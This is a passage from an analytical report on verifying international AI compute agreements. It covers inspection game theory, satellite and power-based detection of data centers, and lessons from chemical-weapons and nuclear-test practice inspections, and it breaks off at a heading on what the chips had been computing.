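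Von Stengel gives a general formula for n events and m inspections. If the penalty is b times the gain, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i events out of n, then, as a share of the gain from a successful violation,

violator's expected gain = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)]

With 20 inspections over 42 events, a violator whose penalty equals its gain can expect 14% of that gain. If the penalty is four times the gain, it can expect less than 0.01%. Twenty inspections are therefore almost as good as inspecting all 42 events when the penalty is four times the gain, but noticeably worse when the two are equal.

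Von Stengel also finds that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the optimal probability of inspecting the next event depends only on how many events and inspections remain. It doesn't depend on how many violations inspectors have already missed, a number real inspectors wouldn't know.

### Announcing the odds

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that announcing an inspection strategy in advance can help the inspector. In his model, the inspector prefers compliance to catching a violation, because even a detected violation means the agreement failed to prevent it. The inspector publishes the odds of an inspection at each event and uses a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide whether to inspect, so the other side knows the odds but not the result.

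In the smallest case, assume that a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one. Without an announcement, the violator cheats in seven rounds out of nine, and the inspector catches two of those seven violations. If the inspector publicly commits to checking the first event with a probability just above one third, waiting becomes slightly better for the violator than cheating at once. The violator then complies at the first event and cheats at the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens in about three rounds out of nine. Violations fall by more than half, while the violator's expected gain hardly changes.

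Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider it reasonable to assume that in arms control only the inspector can make such an announcement. A state that has promised to comply can't openly declare a 30% chance of cheating.

The violator in Maschler's game complies only while inspections remain, so once inspectors had used up a yearly quota, the violator could act freely until January. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public random draw. In the 2,000-site example, a draw that sent inspectors to 24% of flagged sites would produce about ten visits a year and keep the chance of detection just above 20% throughout the year. The number of visits would vary from year to year, and states that want a firm quota may dislike this.

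The inspector also has to keep visiting sites even when violations seem unlikely. If deterrence works, nearly every flagged site complies, and the threshold formula then implies that visits aren't worth their cost. But if the inspector stopped visiting, cheating would become worthwhile again. A binding draw solves this problem, but it requires inspectors to visit sites they believe are compliant.

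### Deterrence when inspectors accuse the innocent

Dresher's inspectors never make mistakes. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, bring in error by treating inspection as an extension of statistical testing. False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give a condition for one version of the game, in which both sides fix their plans at the start. The inspected party complies if

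gain < inspection rate × [(gain + penalty) × detection rate − cost of a false accusation × false accusation rate]

The inspection rate is the share of opportunities to cheat that inspectors check. To deter cheating, it must exceed 21% if the gain from cheating is 1, the penalty is 4, inspectors recognize 95% of violations and false accusations are very rare. In the worst case of overlapping errors described earlier, inspectors condemned a quarter of the compliant sites they visited. If other states punished those innocent parties as harshly as guilty ones, the required rate would rise to 27%. If the gain equaled the penalty, the same false accusations would raise it from 53% to 61%. No number of visits would deter cheating if inspectors accused innocent and guilty parties equally often.

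Avenhaus and Krieger also ask how readily inspectors should raise an alarm. If the inspector announces the procedure in advance, the best choice is the lowest false accusation rate at which the other side still prefers to comply. In their example with one inspection over two periods, the inspected party loses 10 if caught violating and 3 if falsely accused. A sensitive enough test can deter a violation that would gain it 4. If the gain is 6, only a middle range of sensitivity works, because a very cautious test misses too many violations and a very sensitive one accuses compliant parties too often. No level of sensitivity deters a violation with a gain of 12.

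### Access that exposes weaknesses

The deterrence condition implies that a state could always reassure its rivals by opening itself up completely, since certain detection would deter any violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat, provided monitoring doesn't affect military strength. They argue that states seldom make such deals because monitoring usually does affect military strength.

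In this model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by going to war or arming itself. For an agreement with inspections to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race. No agreement is possible if adequate assurance requires more access than is safe. This is more likely when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, or when it shares a site with other secrets.

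Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In Iraq after 1991, the agency responsible for hiding weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it threatened his personal security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections for this reason, even after it had suspended the programs.

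The Iraqi case weakens the earlier proposal that other states could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt. If 90% of violators and 30% of compliant states would refuse, a refusal only triples the odds of a violation. An agreement can still punish refusal as a breach of procedure, but shouldn't treat it as proof of a hidden data center.

Coe and Vaynman's claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without this trade-off is harder to accept, because it assumes the United States would have been satisfied with proof of disarmament. Their evidence for the trade-off itself is stronger, since British and American officials described it in their own records.

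Daley applies the argument to AI and thinks the problem could reinforce itself. Better AI tools would help a monitor detect violations from limited data, but would also help it infer secrets from the same data. The inspected state might respond by sharing less, and opponents of the agreement in the other country could use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

Under Daley's agreement, states would declare large training runs but wouldn't have to cap them. Even this would appeal only to states that don't expect a small lead to become permanent, because a leader that did expect it would lose part of its advantage by warning its rival. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other, and Daley points out that a race for a lasting monopoly may not provide that basis. More accurate inspections wouldn't help if the leading state had no reason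 to sign.

### Whether managed access solves the problem

The best evidence that managed access can work comes from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realized it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Later American proposals limited intrusive inspections to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining chance of detection to be enough.

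An AI agreement could accept a similar loss of accuracy if the temptation to cheat were modest. Suppose managed access cuts the share of violations that inspectors recognize from 95% to 60%. With 20 random visits to the 42 flagged sites, the overall chance of detection falls from 41% to 26%. A 26% chance would still deter a state whose penalty is four times its gain from cheating. If the gain equals the penalty, even 41% is too low to deter the state.

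Counting chips in an undeclared building is like checking missiles at a factory gate, because a narrow observation can be enough. Managed access could therefore work reasonably well for undeclared chips at a commercial site. It would probably fail at an intelligence agency's computing center, where the evidence and the secrets are in the same rooms, as they were in Iraq.

An independent inspection body could help by reporting only whether a state complied. But Coe and Vaynman note that states may doubt its impartiality or fear that a rival's spies have joined it. That fear has some basis, since the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq.

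### Where the assumptions fail

These models usually assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. But a government may not know how much it would itself gain by violating an AI agreement. If inspectors assume that a violator would gain 1 by cheating and lose 4 if caught, they will aim for a detection chance just above 20%. A violator that expects to gain 4, with the same penalty, will cheat unless that chance exceeds 50%. Governments also misjudge what inspections cost the other side. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of weapons and largely missed the threat that inspections posed to the regime.

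The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. During the missile negotiations, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders became willing to accept inspections once they saw that these would embarrass the military without weakening the country. In an AI agreement, a company might hide chips from its own government. The company would receive much of the gain while the state suffered the penalty, so a threat against the state might not deter the people who decide to cheat. The models also leave out states that request inspections in bad faith.

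The least realistic assumption is probably that proven violations are always punished. If other states punish only half of them, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain, the required chance of detection doubles, from 20% to 40% in the first example and from 50% to 100% in the second. A violator may also keep its gain after punishment, because sanctions can't undo the training of a model that it has already copied. If it loses 4 to sanctions but keeps a gain of 1, its net loss is 3, and the required chance of detection is 25%. If it keeps its gain and the sanctions are only as large as that gain, cheating never leaves it worse off. An agreement could make punishment more certain by specifying an automatic response, such as a suspension of chip exports, but a state that inspectors had wrongly accused would suffer the same response.

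## Measurements: how well remote signs pick out AI data centers

The running example assumes a 90% chance of flagging a violating site and a 2% chance of flagging a compliant one. Both rates are invented, and researchers have measured only part of what is needed to replace them. They know fairly well what a large data center looks like from above and have located many of the biggest, but they know much less about how often the same methods would mistake a hospital or a bitcoin mine for an AI data center.

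### Cooling equipment

Much of a large data center's cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the three features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes cooling towers as clusters of large round fans, and backup generators as rows of thin rectangles without fans. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

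Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering one square kilometer around each of the 2,000 candidate sites would cost at least $30,000. The visual patterns vary a good deal and come mostly from American sites, so a method tuned on sites in Texas might do worse in the Persian Gulf.

A cooling tower is stronger evidence of a data center at a small building than at a large one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. If every 10-megawatt data center had one, the sign would have a likelihood ratio of about 33 for a small building but only 2.3 for a large one. The figure of 33 is probably too high, because every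 site on the candidate list has a heavy power supply, and far more than 3% of the compliant sites will therefore have cooling towers.

Analysts can also estimate a site's power use by counting and measuring the fans. Epoch AI uses a model to do this, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that its estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two. For the building by the river, if the estimate were 100 megawatts, the actual power use could be anywhere from 50 to 200 megawatts, or about 35,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents.

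None of this equipment shows which chips are inside. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number and type of chips are hard to work out from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that cameras can't see chips, but considers images valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The bigger limitation for an AI agreement is that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. An ordinary cloud data center that complies with the agreement can therefore look almost exactly like one that violates it.

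### Clymer's classifier and the effect of size

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested how well software could recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

This test is the main support for the claim that satellites reliably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per chip. At the 1.4 kilowatts used earlier, 10 megawatts would supply about 7,000 chips. They don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were only ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. It would take 29 sites without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is above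 90%.

The evidence on small sites is even thinner. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

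The most important number that Koopmanschap and Barten don't report is the false alarm rate. A program that flagged every large industrial building would also find all the data centers above 10 megawatts, but it would be useless for choosing where to send inspectors.

Tests could overstate how well software picks out AI data centers, as they did for oil refineries. *OGNet* (2020) describes software that searches overhead images for refineries. In testing it found every refinery, and 75% of its detections were correct. The researchers then ran it across the United States and removed two regions that produced many false alarms. A manual review of the remaining 1,902 detections confirmed 114 refineries and 336 petroleum terminals, so about 24% were oil sites of some kind and only 6% were refineries. The software also missed more refineries than in testing, finding 73.5% of those on a reference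 list, and it found 23.9% of the listed terminals.

Based on its published scores, the software wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the test images without a refinery, which is better than the 2% in the running example. But about one test image in 80 contained a refinery, and refineries are far rarer in real landscapes, so a larger share of the software's flags would be false there. Software that looks for data centers would face the same base rate problem.

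Koopmanschap and Barten also examine how the signs weaken as facilities get smaller. The table summarizes their analysis for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Pilz and Heim estimated the worldwide counts in 2023. The first count is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese and company-owned data centers.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | Compliant sites that look similar | Data centers at least this large |
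|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Bitcoin mines, chip factories, chemical plants, large hospitals | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, hospitals, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Millions of ordinary businesses | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the same kind of air conditioning as such a site. A site this small has no distinctive features visible from outside, so sharper pictures from aircraft don't make it identifiable.

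### Heat and electricity

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Thermal images published since then suggest that it is more useful for checking whether a known site is running than for finding hidden ones. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit at the Vineland data center. The unit had a reported startup date of October 2025 and cooling equipment across its roof, but the whole building was cold when SynMax surveyed it in March 2026. An analyst with only an ordinary photograph might have counted it as operating.

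Heat is much less useful for telling one kind of computing from another. In December 2025 SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It shows cooling systems and substations, which AI data centers also have. Coarser temperature data may reveal even less. The blogger Andy Masley, criticizing research on whether data centers warm the surrounding land, argues that they look hot from above simply because they are buildings. If he is right, such data couldn't distinguish data centers from other large buildings, such as shopping malls.

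Steady temperature may help identify AI data centers remotely. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips that run around the clock keep a data center within a narrow temperature range all day. Repeated thermal images could therefore rule out buildings that cool down at night, but not bitcoin mines.

Electricity records have the same strength and weakness. A data center's demand is high and almost constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or about 75 megawatts each. In a country with a similar number of mines, flagging sites on power alone could produce more false alarms from mining than the 40 that the running example allows from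 all causes. Analysts would also need the utility's records, which a rival state has little reason to hand over.

Other sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, but only near the building, so they could help confirm a suspicion about one site but not search a country.

### Chip records and human sources

Satellite images can leave it unclear whether a site is an AI data center or another facility, such as a smelter. Sales and customs records can help because they show who bought AI chips, and a smelter has no use for 50,000 of them. The records are much less informative about where the chips went after the sale.

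Remote signs also miss many AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000.

Shipment records alone have revealed far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a little over 400 H100s at the price given earlier. Even when investigators trace smuggled chips, the final buyer may be a university or a cloud company whose work would not violate an AI agreement.

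Secrecy about ownership is also weak evidence. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that American developers often keep their names off projects for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Treating every anonymous owner as suspicious would flag much of the ordinary data center industry.

People who build, supply or work at a site may know exactly what it contains. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could work even if a developer spread its computing over relatively small clusters that satellites would miss. But smaller sites employ fewer people who could come forward. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the companies that supply specialized data center components. Neither proposal has a measured detection rate, and measuring one would be difficult because insiders who stay silent can't be counted. False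 alarms are just as hard to estimate. For example, a worker at a lawful military computing center could honestly report guards, secrecy and rows of servers.

### Why known sites are a poor test

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is the best public survey of large sites. It combines satellite images with permits and company documents. As of its November 23, 2026 update, it covers 96 data centers that together have enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Most are in the United States. The largest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

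The share of the world's AI computing that the survey covers is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put it at about 15% in November 2025, when the survey covered 13 large American sites with roughly 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same 15% to a later total of 20.2 million chips. The 15% estimate is now out of date, since the five largest sites Epoch AI lists have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents together, but the world total has grown too.

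A chip's owner is much easier to identify than its location. On these figures, about 13 million of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced to a company have no location in the survey. Epoch AI could trace another 1.12 million only as far as China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Epoch AI set out to document the largest sites, so the low share of located chips doesn't mean that satellites missed the rest. A broader search would find more. Epoch usually starts with news reports, permits or existing databases, then uses images to confirm the details. It acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites, including many below 100 megawatts that could together hold a lot of computing power.

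This way of searching also limits what the survey can show about detection. Suppose a country has 80 openly built data centers and 20 secret ones, and a method finds all 80 and none of the 20. Researchers who tested it on known sites would report a detection rate of 100%. The true rate would be 80% overall and zero for the secret sites, which verifiers most need to find. Any test that takes its examples from public lists has this problem, because those lists include only sites that somebody has already found.

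Today's commercial developers also have less reason to hide a site than someone evading an agreement would. They may hide their names from competitors for a year, but eventually they need permits, a grid connection and customers. Concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

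The only estimates for secret sites come from models. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that a covert Chinese project begun a year before an agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes competent American enforcement. The commenter gives the group's median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a small share of a much larger future total but about 21 buildings like the one by the river. The post says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

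### How signs combine

Since every sign has innocent explanations, analysts would look for several at once. To avoid counting the same information twice, they can calculate:

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second, among sites that already show the first

Suppose that cooling towers and strong heat are each ten times as common at violating sites as at compliant ones. If the two signs were independent, finding both would multiply the odds of a violation by 100, from 1:999 to about 1:10.

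But the heat comes from the cooling towers. Among sites that have them, perhaps 90% of the violating ones and 80% of the compliant ones are warm when the satellite passes. The second ratio is then only 1.1, so the combined ratio is about 11 and the odds are about 1 to 89, little better than with one sign alone. Evidence of unexplained chip deliveries to the same area would add much more, because a factory's cooling towers don't make such deliveries more likely. With a ratio of 10, that evidence would improve the odds to about 1 to 9.

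Analysts also have to decide whether to flag every site that shows at least one sign or only sites that show both. The table assumes that each sign appears at 70% of violating sites and 5% of the 1,998 compliant ones.

| Rule | Violating sites flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sign alone | 70% | 100 |
| Either of two independent signs | 91% | 195 |
| Both of two independent signs | 49% | 5 |
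| Two signs that always occur together, under either rule | 70% | 100 |

Independent signs let analysts choose between catching more violators and raising fewer false alarms. Signs that always occur together give them no such choice.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual detection and power monitoring as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still draw unusual amounts of power. That is a good reason to expect the two methods to miss different sites, but their false alarms may still coincide. Visible cooling equipment can help rule out a smelter, but not a cloud data center, which has both the power demand and the cooling of an AI site. Chip records and human sources are the best additions to a satellite image because their errors are more likely to have different causes.

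### What the error rates are today

A detection rate of 90% is a reasonable guess for openly built data centers above 10 megawatts. Clymer's results support it, and Epoch AI's work shows that analysts can identify such sites in detail once they know where to look. The rate falls below 10 megawatts, probably steeply, but four missed sites are too few to estimate it.

The assumed false alarm rate of 2% has no comparable support and may be too low. Suppose 100 of the 1,998 compliant candidates are ordinary cloud data centers. Analysts using satellite images would flag nearly all of them, so the false alarm rate would be about 5% even if they flagged no factories. The likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 18, and under the threshold formula an inspection would be justified only if a miss were at least about 56 times as bad as a needless visit. Public records could remove many of those cloud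 sites from the list, though more easily in an open country than a closed one.

Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate before any agreement exists by running a detector over an ordinary industrial region and checking the results on the ground. If they checked about 150 compliant sites and found no false alarms, they could be 95% confident that the rate there is below 2%. The detection rate for secret sites is harder to measure, because a government would have to hide a data center from its own analysts as an exercise. Until one does, the published evidence is compatible with almost any detection rate for a site that a state is determined to hide.

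## Practice inspections: what a visit can and cannot settle

In the running example, inspectors also recognize 95% of the violating sites they visit and wrongly condemn 0.5% of the compliant ones. These rates are invented, like the ones for flags. Practice inspections come closest to testing them. Organizers decide in advance what is hidden at a site, and a team tries to find out. Governments have held such exercises since the late 1980s, for treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The results show much about how inspectors and hosts behave, but far less about how often inspectors are right.

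### British trials and the empty building

While states were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, the British government ran six practice challenge inspections at its own facilities. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the government wanted to know whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security secrets. The trials therefore tested whether an honest host could prove its compliance, which is easier than testing whether inspectors could catch a dishonest host. The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) gave the negotiators in Geneva an analysis of the results. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents, lists later papers on trials at civil chemical plants and on two inspections held jointly with Germany.

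In the early British trials, inspectors had to struggle for every bit of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin reports that they became increasingly frustrated, particularly when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty, and that they then grew more suspicious and made more demands. An honest government can therefore look guilty if it resists every request for access.

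The British responded with a procedure called random selective access, which negotiators later wrote into the convention. The host lets inspectors enter a set number of buildings or rooms, and the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 similar halls and inspectors may enter five. If only one hall holds forbidden equipment, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If five halls do, the chance of finding at least one rises to 81%. The procedure keeps most of the site hidden and is still likely to detect a large violation.

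At least eight countries had held trial inspections by 2002, including the United States, India and Pakistan. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that representatives of the convention's own organization joined some of them. At the workshop recorded in Tucker's volume, John Walker, a British official, summed up his country's experience. In his view, hosts could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. But hosts who seemed too helpful aroused suspicion, because inspectors felt they were being led. He advised inspectors to follow paper trails and not to build the mission around their equipment.

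All these trials used teams of about ten, too few for a large industrial site. The workshop discussed a fictional 700-acre chemical complex that needed 30 inspectors. The two airlines flying to the country each had ten free seats a day, so the whole team couldn't arrive on the same day. A delay like this would give a government more time to empty a data center.

### Two searches for a nuclear test

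The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has run much larger exercises. Its treaty isn't yet in force, so it can only practice inspections. Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes one held in 2008 at a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. In the scenario, instruments detected a tremor at the old test site of a fictional state, Arcania, which blamed an earthquake. A rival state requested an inspection. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes a similar exercise in Jordan in 2014, in which the suspect was the fictional state of Maridia and monitoring stations had also detected radioactive xenon.

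| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened in the scenario | An earthquake, during preparations for a nuclear test | An underground nuclear test |
| Inspectors on site | 40 | 40 |
| Search area | 1,000 square kilometers | 1,000 square kilometers |
| Length of inspection | 23 days, with fieldwork on 17 | 30 days |
| Organizers' spending | About $6 million | About $10 million, plus as much again from donors |

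In Kazakhstan, the organizers had created about a dozen suspicious features for the team to find, including an orange trailer and tent, a patch of scraped earth, and a new concrete platform over a borehole. The inspectors found most of them but couldn't tell whether they formed a pattern. When the inspection ended, the team had no proof of a recent explosion, which was correct because none had taken place.

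However, Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake struck, and the trailer and tent were part of the preparations. Wang Jun, who led the inspectors, called the scenario "very dubious" because the treaty doesn't ban preparations and his team had orders to look for an explosion. Walker, who played the head of the Arcanian side, replied that a real team would also have to investigate features that proved irrelevant. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could face the same dispute if they found a hall with power, cooling and empty racks. The agreement could prevent this by requiring states to declare large data centers before construction is finished.

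In Jordan, the organizers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analyzed them. Inspectors marked 29 areas of interest and within ten days were concentrating on two. At one of these, an old quarry, they saw cracked buildings, freshly plowed land and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Satellite photographs showed that someone had recently improved the road. Gas from holes drilled at the quarry contained xenon and argon isotopes at levels that one expert considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

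Maridia had an innocent explanation for nearly everything. It said the tremor was an earthquake, the xenon in the air came from a factory making medical isotopes, and the radioactive iodine at the quarry was a spill from a groundwater study. Each explanation was possible, but Maridia's account required all three to be true. The inspectors reported the facts and, as the treaty requires, left the judgment to its member states.

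Both teams also made ordinary mistakes and had bad luck. Experts who watched the Jordanian exercise thought that some inspectors had missed obvious signs, and that the team had taken too few samples and underestimated travel times. A camera and some radiation detectors failed, and rodents gnawed through cables almost every day. In Kazakhstan, bad weather delayed the first flight over the area by a few days, and impurities in the local diesel stopped the camp's modern generators. A data center inspection might last only a few days, so a broken instrument or a late start could do more damage.

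### What hosts refused and what they offered instead

For the first two weeks in Kazakhstan, Arcania kept inspectors out of one area, saying that its soldiers were clearing unexploded shells. It then opened part of the area but declared a two-by-two-kilometer square off limits, as the treaty allows, and restricted movement for up to 500 meters around it. Wang considered the extra restriction a breach of the treaty and announced that his team would pack up. After a closed meeting, the two sides agreed that inspectors could fly over the square with a radiation detector.

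On the second-to-last day of the inspection, Walker let Wang look at the trailer and tent from a distance. Wang asked for an environmental sample. Walker wouldn't let him near the trailer, so Walker collected some soil himself and handed it over.

The flight was a much better substitute than the soil because inspectors made the radiation measurements themselves. Walker could have taken the soil from anywhere, so a clean sample would have proved little. At a data center, a list of serial numbers typed by the host would be like Walker's soil, while a power meter that inspectors bring and attach themselves would be closer to the flight.

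Maridia relied more on delay. When inspectors asked to bring in large machines that draw gas from up to five meters underground, the Maridian representative said permission usually took three weeks. The machines arrived within days, but a real violator might have insisted on the full wait. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, so only about 6% would have remained after three weeks. One inspector also gave the hosts a reason to obstruct the team. He was wiping a pipe for residue when its broken cap came off in his hand, and the Maridian side threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again.

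Inspectors still reached the right conclusion about an explosion in both exercises. In Kazakhstan, managed access also worked as intended, protecting a military secret that the treaty didn't cover. But a government could have drawn the same square around a banned weapon, and the inspectors would have had the same difficulty seeing inside.

Instruments can sometimes let inspectors check a secret object without revealing its details. The UK government (2010) describes research on "information barriers" for inspecting nuclear warheads. These devices take a measurement, compare it with agreed criteria and show only whether the object passes or fails. A similar device at a data center could show whether power use had exceeded an agreed level, without revealing the hourly pattern. Both sides would first have to trust the device, which would be hard to arrange at an undeclared site.

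### How far to trust the exercises

The two large exercises produced one correct result at a compliant site and one at a violating site. A single success is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. To be 95% confident that inspectors recognize at least 95% of violations, organizers would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost more than $1 billion at the price of the exercise in Jordan.

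The exercises were also designed to be solvable. Ward Hawkins, who chaired the group that created the Jordanian event, told Mackby that the group had studied 150 locations to find the best place to test the inspection techniques. He wanted a scenario that would help the inspectors narrow their search. A real violator would choose a place where those techniques would work poorly. Inspectors in an exercise also know that someone has planted clues, which gives them good reason to keep looking. In the running example, by contrast, only about 4% of flagged sites are in violation, and a team that has visited 20 battery factories may be less alert at the next one.

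Some of the evidence was artificial. Adding gas to a sample tests whether a laboratory can detect it, but not whether gas from a real explosion would have reached the surface. In Kazakhstan, controllers had to invent the results of sample analysis because the hosts wouldn't allow real analysis. Neither team drilled for radioactive material deep underground. Arms Control Today describes radioactive material found by drilling as indisputable proof of a test, so the exercises left out the method most likely to settle a real dispute. A research paper in a collection published by the CTBTO (2026) says that this wasn't a drawback, since drilling is a last resort.

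The exercises were harder than real inspections in one respect, because they gave inspectors less time than the treaty would, which is up to 130 days. Wang complained that his team was short of time.

Organizers have reasons to publicize success. The 2008 exercise was partly a political signal that the inspection system would be ready, and the British trials were meant to influence a negotiation. Outsiders, such as Mackby, are more willing to list faults, but they don't report error rates either.

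The CTBTO's third large exercise was due to run in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) describes teams searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. A full evaluation will probably take months. After the Jordanian exercise, the organizers planned workshops for the following April and June, and an action plan for the end of that year.

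### What inspectors could find at an AI site

Inspectors at the building by the river would have a much smaller area to search. If the building holds 70,000 H100s, at eight per server, it has 8,750 servers. Suppose the host says these are ordinary cloud servers with no AI chips. Inspectors could use random selective access to open 60 servers of their choice. If at least 5% of the servers contained AI chips, or about 3,500 chips in all, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding some.

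A visit is much worse at ruling out a small violation. To have the same chance of finding 16 chips in two servers, inspectors would have to open about 6,800 of the 8,750 servers. They would also need to know they had seen every room. One check is to compare the power entering the building with the power reaching the halls they visited, since a large gap could mean there is another hall.

Counting the chips takes longer than finding them but is still feasible. If reading the serial numbers in one server takes a minute, ten inspectors could cover the whole building in about 15 hours. The manufacturer's sales records might then show who bought the chips and when. Inspectors could also trace the network cables. Fast connections among thousands of chips would show that the chips could work together on one training run, but not that they had.

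Some of this evidence would survive a long delay, but some could disappear before inspectors reached the site. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Evidence | What it could show | How fast a violator could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and cooling plant | The most computing the site could support | Weeks or longer |
| Sales and electricity records held by other companies | How many chips arrived and how heavily the site ran | Slowly, if at all |
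| Chips and servers | The number and type of chips | Hours for a few racks, days for a full hall |
| Network cables | Whether the chips could work together | Hours to days |
| Files and activity logs | What the chips had computed | Minutes to hours |
| Contents of the chips' working memory | What the chips are computing now | Seconds after losing power |

Emptying the building would be hard to conceal. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 8,750 of them weigh over 1,100 tonnes and would fill more than 50 large trucks. If 25 pairs of workers each removed a server every half hour, the job would take a week around the clock. They could save time by taking only the boards that hold the chips, but the empty servers left behind would be evidence. Satellite monitoring of the gates after the request would make either plan riskier.

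### What the chips had been computing

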